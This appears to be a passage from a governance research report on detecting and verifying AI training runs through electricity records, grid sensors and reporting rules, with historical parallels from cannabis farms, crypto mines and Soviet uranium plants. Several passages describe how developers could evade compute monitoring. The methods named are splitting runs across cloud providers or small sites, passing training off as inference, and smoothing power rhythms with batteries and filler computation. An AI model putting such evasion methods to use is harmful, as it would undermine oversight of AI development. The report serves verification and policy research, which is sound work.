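A 6 Gbps link is far less suspicious. Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic as very low in effectiveness against both companies and states. Most traffic is encrypted, so an observer sees only how much data moves and where it goes, and an operator can disguise both. Limiting bandwidth would hinder training more, but Rahman rejects it for the public internet because the limits would have to be far below what households use now.

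Baker and colleagues propose installing devices at declared sites to intercept the data passing between chips, so that software can check it against the work the operator declared. They say a verifier would also have to rule out hidden data centres and large, decentralized collections of chips, which devices at declared sites cannot do.

### Splitting a run among cloud providers

A developer who rents chips could avoid a reporting limit by dividing a run among several cloud companies. Governance researchers call this structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to stay below the amount a bank must report. If thirteen providers split a 10^26 FLOP run equally, each would see only 7.7×10^24 FLOP.

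Seferis and Fist (2025) argue that authorities could detect training spread across sites. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this argument depends on every provider being able to recognize training on its own chips. If a customer can pass training off as inference, the provider has nothing to report.

Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier is meant to fill that gap by recognizing training, but providers would also have to report jobs well below the 10^26 limit, and someone would have to link accounts that belong to the same developer. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

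A power meter adds little here, since the provider already knows from its billing records how many chips each customer rented and for how long. In this example, each share is about 5.4 million chip-hours, which no provider could overlook. Detection is harder when the provider helps the developer or belongs to a government that does.

### Better chips and algorithms

The power needed for a given level of capability also falls every year, even if nobody spreads out the work. Rahman uses much the same figure as EPRI for better training methods, a saving of two-thirds a year. Chips improve too. If the 62% gain in efficiency from the H100 to the B200 represents two years of progress, chips do about 27% more computing per watt each year. Together, the two trends would cut the power needed by a factor of 3.8 a year:

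| Years from now | Power to train an equally capable model in a month | Power per site, with thirteen sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 MW | 10 MW |
| 1 | 34 MW | 2.6 MW |
| 2 | 9 MW | 0.7 MW |
| 3 | 2.3 MW | 0.2 MW |

After two years, a single site could therefore be too small for observers to find reliably. These rates are averages of past progress and could change considerably. Rahman assumes that under a treaty restricting AI research, training methods would improve by 50% a year and chips by 6%. At those rates, the fall from 130 MW to 10 MW would take about five and a half years.

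How much this matters depends on the verifier's goal. The most capable models have needed more power each year, because developers have increased computing faster than efficiency has improved, so a verifier looking for the largest runs still has large sites to find. A verifier trying to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of dangerous capability has to look for smaller sites every year, and the treaty would have to keep lowering its compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites would be the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold fell. They expect tracking new chips and monitoring known ones to hold up better.

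Spreading training across sites is most dangerous to a treaty with a low threshold. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 1.3 MW for a month. Split across thirteen sites, that is 100 kW per site, about as much as a medium-sized business uses. Rahman modelled a case that is even harder to detect, in which no site has more computing power than 16 H100s, or roughly 20 kW. In that case, hardware costing less than $2 million could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

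Exceeding 10^26 FLOP in the same way would take $3.8 billion of hardware at several thousand sites. The model would be only about as good as one trained at a single large site with a fifth of the computation, mainly because such small sites cannot hold a large enough model. These estimates rest on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies training at once, so they are most uncertain for the largest runs. A developer at that scale would also need many more chips and workers than a single site requires, and each purchase or employee could expose the project.

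## What do utilities and grid operators record, and who may see it?

Utilities and grid operators know how much electricity a large data centre uses and when. Some also have sensors, installed to protect the grid, that are fast enough to detect the rhythm of a training run's power use. Confidentiality rules keep most of these records from outsiders. By early December 2026, no authority had publicly reported using the records to oversee AI training.

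### Records from before the site opens

A US data centre with 100,000 H100s and a load of 130 MW would appear in utility files years before it received its first chip. The developer first sends the utility a connection request, which gives the location, the power it wants and the start date. Engineers then study whether the grid can supply that much. If it can, the developer and the utility sign a service contract, usually not public, that sets a maximum load and usually a schedule for reaching it. The site also needs permits for its substation and backup generators, and these are often public.

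These files may soon show what a site is used for as well as its size. On 4 May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, sent grid companies an alert about data centres. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks planners to collect each site's expected highest and lowest load, how fast its load can change, and when it will use its own generators. It also asks them to record what the site is for, with AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining among the examples. A site with several uses may give a percentage for each. If an operator later converts a cryptocurrency mine to AI training, planners should review the site again.

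That would give utilities a direct record of the type of work, but the record would rely on the operator's own description. The alert is only a recommendation. Grid companies had to tell NERC by 3 August 2026 how they were responding, but they face no penalty for ignoring the alert.

Planned load is a poor guide to actual load, partly because some developers request power for speculative projects. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs and other measures to discourage this. In October 2026 the US Department of Energy told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, that it would help to track continuously whether projects open, shrink, are delayed or fall through. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the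 department wanted to assign the cost of new power plants fairly.

The same tracking would be useful to a verifier. If a site draws 60 MW under a 130 MW contract, the operator may still be waiting for chips or may be generating the rest of its power itself, and a verifier couldn't tell which from the contract alone.

### Records from after it opens

Once the site is running, several instruments measure its load at very different rates. The table compares these rates with the two readings a second that Kimpson and colleagues' tracker needs to detect a training rhythm.

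| Record | Usual interval | Compared with two readings a second | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection request, load study and contract | Once, with updates | No readings | Planned size and timing, and perhaps the declared use |
| Substation and generator permits | Once per permit | No readings | Location and equipment capacity |
| Billing meter | 15 minutes to an hour | 1,800 to 7,200 times too slow | Total energy, peaks and daily pattern |
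| Control-room readings | 1–5 seconds | 2 to 10 times too slow | Starts, stops, failures and slow rhythms |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30, 60 or 120 readings a second | 15 to 60 times faster than necessary | The rhythm of training |
| Waveform recorder | Thousands of readings a second | Fast enough, but usually records only during disturbances | Fast electrical events |

A billing meter would record about 32.5 MWh every 15 minutes at the example site. A 29-day training run would produce about 2,800 nearly identical readings, but so could a month of batch inference.

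Control rooms monitor and switch equipment remotely through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Its readings are too infrequent for the tracker but could still show a slower rhythm. One reading a second is enough to follow cycles longer than two seconds, including the 0.2 Hz and 0.4 Hz rhythms at the AI training site in Dominion's records. One reading every five seconds would show only cycles longer than ten seconds.

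### Can grid sensors capture the training rhythm?

Phasor measurement units (PMUs) are the most promising of these instruments. A PMU samples voltage and current thousands of times a second and uses the samples to estimate the strength and timing of the grid's 60 Hz wave. It reports these estimates 30 to 120 times a second, and the utility can use them to calculate power.

*Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026) examines how well PMUs capture power swings from data centres. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues wrote it for NASPI, a US government-funded initiative on grid sensors. They conclude that PMUs work well for slow swings but can miss or understate fast ones, because their calculations filter out frequencies far from 60 Hz.

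| Frequency of the swing | Test | Share of the swing that the PMU reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | Simulation, 120 reports a second | Essentially all |
| 5 Hz | Commercial PMU, 30 or 60 reports a second | Essentially all |
| 8 Hz | Commercial PMU, 60 reports a second | 91% |
| 20 Hz | Simulation, 60 reports a second | About 20% |

The weakness matters for protecting turbines but much less for detecting training, because Chatterjee and colleagues put training's iteration cycle at 0.1–1 Hz. Choukse and colleagues' production trace has a wider range, 0.2–3 Hz, but this is still below the frequencies that the tested PMU distorted.

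Fast swings can still appear as slower ones. In October 2024 a PMU near a large cryptocurrency mine in Texas showed a 25 MW swing at about 7.5 Hz, but a faster recorder at the same place showed that the real swing was 50 MW at about 23 Hz. Similarly, a PMU that reports 30 times a second could make an electrical fault at 29 Hz look like a one-second training rhythm, although its filter would shrink the swing. A verifier would want to check an alarm against a faster recorder.

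Chatterjee and colleagues recommend using PMUs and waveform recorders together. Continuous waveform recording is expensive because it produces so much data. Dominion's trial at 66 substations generated 3.9 terabytes a day, or about 60 gigabytes per substation. Two eight-byte power readings a second would come to only about 1.4 megabytes a day, so data volume is not an obstacle to looking for training runs.

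One solution is to analyse the waveform at the substation and send only the frequency, size and duration of any swing. This might suit a verifier too, because those three figures could be enough to detect a steady training rhythm while exposing less about the operator's work than the full trace.

Utilities now have their own reason to collect this data. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has proposed barring large loads from repeatedly changing by more than 10 MW within five seconds. American Transmission Company, in the upper Midwest, has proposed a limit of 25 MW. If the example site's load dipped by 30% in each training cycle, it would swing by about 39 MW and exceed both limits. To enforce these limits, utilities would need much the same readings as a verifier looking for training.

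Not every rule would produce useful records, though. The lowest frequency band in the Long Island utility's limits starts at 1 Hz, so a monitoring system built only for those limits could miss many training runs.

Utilities have put PMUs at many points on the transmission network, but not at every data centre, and a PMU on a line that serves several customers measures their combined load. NERC's alert asks transmission companies to install recorders for data centres or get access to the owners' recorders. These would record continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution during a disturbance. The low-resolution recording would need at least a few readings a second to capture the training rhythm.

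### Who can see the records

A utility sees its own customers' meter readings. Grid operators see the readings they need to keep the system stable, and utility regulators can usually demand more under confidentiality orders. Outsiders see little of this data. Colorado's privacy rule, for example, lets a utility release combined figures only if they cover at least 15 customers and no customer accounts for 15% or more of the total. A large data centre in a small town would exceed that share, so the utility couldn't release even the town's total.

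Utilities can track a site's total load but usually can't see how much goes to computing and how much to cooling, according to ARI's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*, an article from a US advocacy group. Energy Central's *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use* notes that companies still treat most data on their energy use as proprietary. The US government's main estimate of data-centre electricity use, in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), therefore comes from a model based on equipment shipments and the typical consumption of each device.

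Developers also hide their names while they negotiate. They often ask utilities and local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and apply through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. In 2024, Entergy Louisiana asked regulators to approve new power plants to serve Laidley LLC, a subsidiary of Meta. Developers usually do this because of land prices and competition, but someone searching utility filings for AI companies by name could miss their largest sites.

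The utility itself probably knows who is behind such a name, because it wants to be sure of being paid. A US law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026 strengthens that motive. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) requires utilities to get financial guarantees or other funding from the operator before they build infrastructure for a large computing site, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026).

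A landlord may have a single electricity account for a campus that it rents to several companies. The utility would then see only the campus's total load, while the landlord's own meters would show what each tenant used. To track one developer, a verifier would also need the landlord's records.

Confidentiality rules restrict routine sharing, but a legislature or court can order access, as courts already do when police seek household records.

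### New reporting rules

Governments have started to collect data-centre figures centrally, mainly to plan the grid and divide its costs. The US government's energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), began with three voluntary pilot surveys. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each to report on at least one site.

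On 27 November 2026, EIA proposed a national version. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover every US site with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, and that EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year. The agency plans to start in 2027 and is taking comments until 26 January. Its notice does not state whether companies must answer, but in April EIA's head told two senators that the agency planned a mandatory survey, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026).

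An annual survey would reveal little about any one training run. A 10^26 FLOP run needs 91 GWh, about 8% of what the example site would use in a year at a constant 130 MW. The senators had also asked for hourly and peak figures, which would at least show when a site was busy. EIA would publish only combined totals. The law protecting the answers allows EIA to use them only for statistics, so EIA could not pass one company's figures to an AI regulator for enforcement.

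BAAJA adds utilities as a second source of data. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that utilities will have to state separately how much electricity they sell to data centres. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*, from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), reports that EIA must add computing sites to Form 861, its existing survey of utilities. Because these figures come from the seller, they could provide a check on what data centre operators tell EIA.

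A follow-up bill, S. 5848, could affect how companies describe their sites. The Senate passed it on 3 December, and Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, expected a House vote around 8 December. The bill would exempt data centres that mainly provide internet or communications services from paying for some grid upgrades. The environmental law group Earthjustice thinks the exemption might extend to companies that run inference. If so, operators would have a financial reason to declare that their sites run inference rather than training, and the declarations that NERC wants would be less reliable.

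In Texas, Senate Bill 6 has applied since June 2025 to new loads of 75 MW or more. Developers must describe their backup generators and disclose similar requests for electric service they have made elsewhere in the state, which helps planners remove duplicates. The law doesn't regulate what a site's computers do.

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 covers much smaller sites and requires more data. Operators report to a European database each site's yearly energy use, the share used by computing equipment, water use, waste heat and data traffic. Traffic could be a weak clue to the type of work. A site that only trains models exchanges little data with the outside world, but a site serving a chatbot might not look very different, because text answers are small too. The public sees totals for each country and for the EU, while the figures for individual sites stay confidential. Sites that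 serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, so the database would not include a secret military project.

| Scheme | Smallest site covered | Main information | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 | 500 kW of computing equipment | Yearly energy, water, heat and traffic | In force, with reports due each May |
| EIA's national survey | 1 MW of computing equipment | Yearly energy use and site characteristics | Proposed |
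| NERC registration | 20 MW, connected at 60 kV or more | Would make operators subject to reliability standards | Draft, from April |
| Large-load register in PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern US | 50 MW | Names and sizes of large loads | Approved by FERC |
| NERC reliability standard | 50 MW, connected at 100 kV or more | Duties to protect the grid | Filed with FERC |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Similar requests and backup generators | In force |

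The thresholds suit grid planning better than AI oversight. If a developer split the example run among thirteen 10 MW sites, each site would be large enough for the EU database and EIA's survey but too small for the other four schemes, which deal with the grid companies that have the fast sensors.

### Do AI regulators use these records?

The main frontier-AI laws in US states rely mainly on what developers disclose about their own models, not on electricity data. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act centre on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties and adds yearly independent audits from 2028, in which an auditor might choose to look at power records.

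The EU comes closest to requiring developers to report the energy used by a training run. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how much computing they used for training and how much energy the model consumed, and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

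Measured energy could reveal that a developer has greatly understated its computing. On the earlier assumptions, a run declared at 3×10^25 FLOP should have used about 27 GWh on H100s, so a meter reading of 91 GWh would need explaining. However, a developer that does not know how much energy a run used may estimate it from the amount of computing. That estimate will always agree with the declared computing, even if the declaration is false.

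The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, also runs the data-centre database, so in principle it could compare a developer's energy figure with the consumption of the site where the training took place. The comparison would be rough, because the database holds one yearly total for all the work at a site. The Commission could not make it at all for the many models trained outside the EU.

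## How well has electricity use exposed cannabis farms, cryptocurrency mines and uranium plants?

Electricity use has exposed thousands of illegal cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines, and in 1959 it let US intelligence estimate the power supply of a secret Soviet uranium plant to within about 10%. The accuracy of most of these searches is unknown, because the authorities counted what they found but not what they missed or whom they wrongly suspected. The searches worked especially well against people who stole electricity. They became harder as equipment grew more efficient, and centrifuges removed most of the signal from uranium enrichment.

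### Lists of heavy users in Sacramento

Indoor cannabis farms run strong lamps, usually for 18 hours a day while the plants are young and 12 hours once they mature. A house full of these plants therefore uses far more electricity than its neighbours, and its load rises and falls at regular times.

In Sacramento, California, police began asking the public utility for lists of heavy users in about 2014. The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), a court filing, describes how this worked from July 2023:

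1. About every three months, a police employee asked the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) for all homes in certain zip codes that used at least 2,800 kWh a month.
2. SMUD sent back names, addresses and monthly totals, and the police removed homes outside the city.
3. SMUD checked the remaining homes for a 12-hour or 18-hour pattern and returned a shorter list.
4. The police generally sent a warning letter to homes that used less than 8,000 kWh and investigated those that used more.

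The threshold of 2,800 kWh a month is an average of 3.8 kW, about three times what a typical American home uses. Before seeking a search warrant, the police generally supplemented the electricity data by looking at the house from outside and checking other sources.

The city reported that nearly 97% of its investigations into illegal growing began with SMUD's data. That figure shows how heavily the police relied on the lists, but not how accurate the lists were. SMUD passed on more than 33,000 tips in a decade, according to EFF, the digital-rights group whose lawyers sued to stop the practice. EFF does not report how many led to cannabis, and the same address could appear more than once.

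Warrant records do not settle the question either. The public radio station CapRadio reviewed more than 40 search warrant applications from 2018 and 2019 and found that police had often done little in-person surveillance before applying. But homes that police flagged and then dropped would not appear in those records.

High electricity use has many innocent causes, including electric heating, a heated pool and a large house. One SMUD analyst admitted to using 3,500 kWh in a month. The pattern check should have removed many such homes, but mistakes still had serious consequences. Alfonso Nguyen uses a wheelchair and needs more electricity because of a spinal injury. He swore in *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen* (2025) that county sheriff's deputies came to his home twice. On the first visit, he says, they pushed past him without a warrant, searched the house and found nothing. On the second,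 he says, they accused him of growing cannabis, threatened to arrest him and told him that SMUD had reported his electricity use.

People also influenced which homes were suspected. EFF quotes a SMUD analyst who considered one home suspicious because it was "4k [kWh], Asian". EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* reports that the city imposed nearly $100 million in fines in two years, more than 85% of them on owners of Asian descent. SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) denies that the utility edited its lists to leave only Asian-sounding names.

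More efficient lamps weakened the signal. The threshold was 7,000 kWh a month in 2014, but the police lowered it several times, and by 2023 it was 60% lower. The city explained that growers were using more efficient equipment to avoid detection. Each reduction let the police look for smaller loads but also put more ordinary homes on the first list.

Data too unreliable to accuse one household can still be useful for statistics. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *Indoor Cannabis Cultivation* (2026) describes a model that uses electricity consumption to estimate how common indoor growing is in each region. If the department knew how often the model was wrong, it could correct a regional total without knowing which homes the model had misclassified.

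### Extra meters and thermal cameras

Some growers bypass the meter, so their bills look normal and they don't appear on lists of heavy users. A second meter farther up the line can detect the unbilled electricity. In *People v. Stanley*, a 1999 California case, police asked a utility to put a meter on the pole outside a house. It recorded much more electricity than the customer's bills showed. The police used the difference to help obtain a search warrant and found cannabis.

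An extra meter can also record the pattern of use. In Calgary, Canada, police suspected that Daniel Gomboc was growing cannabis and asked the power company to install a recording ammeter, which measures current over time. DWW's *Supreme Court of Canada considers privacy of utility customer data* explains that the device could show the 12- and 18-hour lighting cycles used to grow cannabis. The police already had other evidence. *Top Court Backs Police Use Of Power Records To Spot*, a newspaper report reposted by the Media Awareness Project, describes moisture pouring from ice-caked vents and a bare roof among snow-covered ones. After five days of readings, police obtained a warrant and seized 165 kg of cannabis.

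Nearly all the electricity that lamps use becomes heat, so police also tried thermal cameras. In 1992 US federal agents in a parked car pointed one at Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon. The garage roof and one wall were warmer than the rest of the house, and the house was warmer than its neighbours. The agents used these readings, informants' tips and Kyllo's electricity bills to get a warrant, and found more than 100 cannabis plants.

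In both cases, police already suspected a particular house, and the electricity or heat reading supported their suspicion. Neither case shows how well the method would work on every house in a city.

### What the courts allowed

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that using the thermal camera was a search and therefore presumably required a warrant. The majority objected to the police learning about the inside of a home with technology that the public did not generally have. Industrial sites get less protection. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the court let environmental inspectors photograph a chemical complex from the air without a warrant. An agency that took thermal images of a suspected data centre would probably be in a stronger legal position than the agents outside Kyllo's home, but neither case decided whether it would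 need a warrant.

In *R. v. Gomboc* (2010), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed the ammeter evidence by seven votes to two. According to the legal blog post *Power to disclose* (2010), four of the seven judges thought that electricity use revealed nothing about the intimate activities of the people in the house, and noted that customers could ask the electricity company to keep their information confidential. The other three relied mainly on the local rules that let the company share this information, so the decision does not give police everywhere in Canada unlimited access to it.

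The frequency of readings can also matter legally. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled that a city utility was conducting a search when it read household meters every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable because the city wanted the data to run its electricity network rather than to prosecute people, but warned that it might rule differently if the city took readings more often or gave the police easier access to the data. A meter that detects the rhythm of AI training would take readings 1,800 times as often, though from a business rather than a home.

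The main question in the Sacramento case was whether police could search everyone's records in the hope of finding a crime. State law let SMUD share customer data for an "ongoing investigation", and SMUD's request form had that phrase already printed on it. EFF's *Stipulation re Voluminous Evidence* (2025) includes a 2015 email in which a sheriff's employee asked for "another list" of likely indoor farms.

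In November 2025 the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled that regular requests for lists covering whole zip codes did not amount to an ongoing investigation. Its *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated 8 January, ordered SMUD to stop sharing such lists without an ongoing investigation. But the court rejected the claim that the program violated the state constitution, and it ruled in favour of the city and its police chief. EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) requested about $2.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers.

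The police had made no such request since November 2024, so the judgment mainly affects future searches. An AI regulator that wanted to search all of a utility's records for unusual loads would be legally safer relying on a law that clearly allowed it than on an exception meant for individual investigations.

### Finding miners who steal electricity

Cryptocurrency miners run specialized computers that make huge numbers of guesses, and those who guess correctly earn digital coins. The machines usually run day and night, so a mine's electricity use is steadier than a cannabis farm's. Electricity is a miner's main running cost, so some miners have a strong reason to steal it.

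Utilities can find stolen electricity with a feeder balance, which compares the energy entering a local line with the energy that customers' meters record:

unexplained energy = energy entering the line − total of customers' readings − expected losses

For example, suppose 100 MWh enters a line in a month, the customers' meters add up to 80 MWh and the wires should lose 3 MWh. The remaining 17 MWh corresponds to a constant unmetered load of about 23 kW, or perhaps seven modern mining machines. The utility then has to search only that line for the building. Smart meters make the comparison easier because the utility can read them all for the same hour.

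Malaysia has used this method on a large scale. In November 2025 its energy ministry reported that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had found 13,827 premises mining cryptocurrency with stolen electricity since 2020, at a cost of 4.6 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion). The utility was installing smart meters at local substations to spot the gaps. The figures don't show how many mines the utility missed.

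The average loss was about $80,000 per site. At 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy 800 MWh, enough to run a 91 kW load for a year. Sites this small can be found only because their operators steal electricity.

Miners responded by moving often and hiding their heat and noise. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Malaysian police used drones to look for hot buildings and handheld sensors to check for irregular power use. Miners set up in empty shops and abandoned houses, put up heat shields and played recordings of birdsong to cover the sound of the fans.

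### Mining bans in Iran and China

Iran legalised cryptocurrency mining in 2019 for licensed operators, who had to pay more for electricity than ordinary customers. Many miners avoided the higher price by operating without a licence. During blackouts in May 2021, President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining for about four months and said around 85% of it was unlicensed. The state electricity company also offered rewards to informants, which suggests that its own records were not enough to find unlicensed miners.

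In June 2021 Tehran's police chief announced that officers had seized 7,000 mining machines from an abandoned factory. If each machine drew 1.5–3 kW and all ran at once, they would have drawn 10–21 MW, as much as a cluster of roughly 8,000 to 16,000 H100s. Someone was able to install that much computing equipment in a capital city without permission, but the authorities eventually found it.

In China, a power company's report of unusual losses led police to nearly 4,000 cryptocurrency mining machines in Zhenjiang in 2019. The miners had stolen electricity worth almost 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. But when China banned all mining in 2021, miners who paid for their electricity were harder to find.

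The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates where bitcoin mining takes place, reported that China's share of the world total fell to zero in July and August 2021 and was back at about 22% by September. If bitcoin mining used 100 TWh of electricity a year worldwide, that share would mean miners in China were drawing about 2.5 GW in violation of the ban. The estimate relies on miners' internet addresses, which they can disguise, so the sudden fall and recovery may partly reflect miners hiding their location. Some local officials may also have tolerated the mining. Even so, the Chinese government did not quickly end the mining, despite its strong control over electricity companies.

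Cryptocurrency mining machines hardly need to communicate, so an owner can divide a gigawatt among thousands of buildings with little loss. AI developers don't fully share this advantage.

### Miners who pay their bills

In January 2024 EIA ordered 82 mining companies to report their electricity use monthly. It used an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public comment period. The mining company Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued in February, arguing that there was no emergency. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, and within days EIA agreed to abandon it and destroy the answers it had received.

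The agency could still propose a survey through the normal process, as it is now doing for data centres. The dispute showed how easily legal objections can stop a hurried attempt to collect data, even about large sites whose owners pay for their electricity and don't hide their location. It did not establish a right to keep electricity use secret from the government.

Investigators can also detect heavy electricity use correctly but mistake its cause. In May 2021, West Midlands Police raided an industrial unit in Sandwell, England, that they believed was a cannabis farm. Visitors came and went throughout the day, the building had a lot of wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had detected considerable heat. Officers found about 100 computers mining bitcoin with stolen electricity. The drone's camera could not show whether lamps or computers were producing the heat.

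### Estimating Soviet uranium production

Estimating a uranium enrichment plant's output from its electricity use is the closest historical parallel to estimating an AI site's computing from its power supply. Most reactors and all uranium bombs need a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. Early enrichment plants raised that share by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The pumps used enormous amounts of electricity, and a plant's output was proportional to the power it consumed.

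Lowenhaupt, in *The Decryption of a Picture*, describes how the CIA estimated the power supply of Soviet nuclear sites in the Urals. In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once managed power flows for Boston's electricity company, noticed a photograph in a Soviet magazine. It showed a control room with a diagram of the regional grid on the wall. Censors had covered the names and meters, but Reeves worked out most of the diagram:

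1. He recognized a hydroelectric station near Perm from the way its power lines connected, because a Soviet trade journal had published the same layout.
2. He followed the lines from there to other stations. British visitors had counted the generators at two of them, and the numbers matched the symbols on the wall.
3. He placed the lines on a map with the help of balloon photographs, reports from returned prisoners of war and published line lengths. A Soviet book described one line as running "to Sverdlovsk", but its stated length of 102 miles ended at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of the diffusion plant.
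4. He calculated how much power the generating stations and lines could deliver to each nuclear site.

The work took about eight months and drew on 103 Soviet publications. In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the diffusion plant was supplied with 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, about half of what the American plant at Oak Ridge used. Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed the site, and analysts estimated from the pictures that his figure was about 10% too high. That would put the true figure at roughly 910 MW, within his margin of error.

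Other results were less certain. Reeves estimated that the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym used 150 MW, plus or minus 30%, but clouds kept the U-2 from photographing it. He also found that a closed site near Nizhnyaya Tura was supplied with up to 100 MW, but he didn't know what the power was for. The U-2 photographs showed substations much as he had expected, and the site turned out to make and store nuclear weapons.

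CIA economists instead tried estimating all the electricity generated in an area and subtracting what ordinary customers used. This method is less precise for small targets. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, a later study based on satellite images, put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW. A 5% error in that figure would be 325 MW, which is tolerable when looking for a 1,000 MW plant but more than enough to hide a 130 MW data centre.

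*Cold War Atomic Intel* describes secret Soviet nuclear cities deep in forests and missing from maps. But their power lines needed wide clearings through the trees, which balloon cameras recorded. *Mission to Birch Woods* recounts that US analysts wanted spy-plane photographs of enrichment plants partly to estimate the plants' power use, but needed months to interpret them.

### How centrifuges removed the signal

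A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, which pushes the heavier molecules outwards. The industry measures the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, says gaseous diffusion uses about 2,500 kWh per SWU and modern centrifuges use about 50 kWh, so the often-quoted ratio of fifty to one is about right. Older or less efficient centrifuges use more electricity.

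| | Gaseous diffusion | Modern centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per SWU | 2,500 kWh | 50 kWh |
| Power for the output of a 1,000 MW diffusion plant | 1,000 MW | 20 MW |
| Average power for one bomb's worth a year (about 5,000 SWU) | 1.4 MW | 29 kW |

A small centrifuge plant could therefore produce enough uranium for a bomb each year using about as much electricity as 24 American homes, plus whatever the rest of the building needed. Searching a national grid's records for such a small load would be hopeless. Iran's centrifuge plant at Natanz became public knowledge in August 2002 because an Iranian exile group announced it at a press conference.

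Centrifuges also made a known site harder to assess. The Soviet Union began using them on an industrial scale at Verkh-Neyvinsk in the early 1960s, only a few years after Reeves had estimated the site's power supply. Modern centrifuges using 100 MW would produce as much enriched uranium as a diffusion plant using 5,000 MW. An analyst who knew a site's exact power use but assumed the wrong technology could therefore misjudge its output by a factor of fifty.

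### What carries over to AI sites

Centrifuges made uranium enrichment about fifty times more efficient. A bomb needs a certain amount of enriched uranium however efficiently a country produces it, so each gain in efficiency made enrichment easier to hide. At recent rates, the power needed for a given AI capability would fall by the same factor in about three years, or in a little over eight at the slower rates Rahman expects under a treaty. Training a model to a fixed level of capability would likewise become easier to hide, but a race to build the best model would not.

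Feeder balances will be less useful against AI developers than they were against miners. A company or government that pays for its electricity leaves no gap between what the grid delivers and what the meters record. The method could still help at a declared site, where an operator might run a secret cable around the verifier's meter. If two meters on a 130 MW supply are each accurate to 0.5%, they could disagree by 1.3 MW without any cheating. That is enough to power about 1,000 H100s, so only a larger gap would be suspicious.

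AI sites are easier to investigate than cannabis farms because they are so large. Sacramento's police had to choose among 650,000 customers and treated an average load of 3.8 kW as suspicious. A 130 MW data centre uses about 34,000 times as much, and few customers in any country use that much. An inspector could visit each of them, and a mistake would mean inspecting a factory rather than sending armed police to someone's home. That advantage disappears if a treaty's threshold is low enough to cover sites of 100 kW.

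A regular rhythm in electricity use can help identify an operation, but the operator may be able to change it. Cannabis growers can divide their plants between two rooms and light each for 12 hours in turn, which keeps the total load steady. Batteries and filler computation can steady the load of AI training in much the same way.

However, a fast meter could sometimes correct the kind of mistake police made in Sandwell. Mining machines work independently, so they don't need to pause together every second, as the chips in a synchronized training run do. A mine's power could still fluctuate for other reasons, but the swings at the Texas mine, for example, were far too fast to come from an ordinary training cycle.

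## How would an international agreement use electricity meters?

Proposed agreements would use electricity data mainly to search for undeclared data centres and to check that the chips at a declared site did only the work their operator reported. The search relies on utility records or sensors on the grid. The check needs sealed meters at the data centre and some way to confirm the operator's reports, because a meter reading alone cannot show whether the work was permitted.

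### What the proposals ask for

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that five would use electricity consumption to look for hidden sites. Wasil and colleagues list this among the methods a state can use without the other side's consent. The state could obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. Scher and Thiergart also include this method, but they trust tracking chips more. The other three of these five proposals are Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025), and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI.

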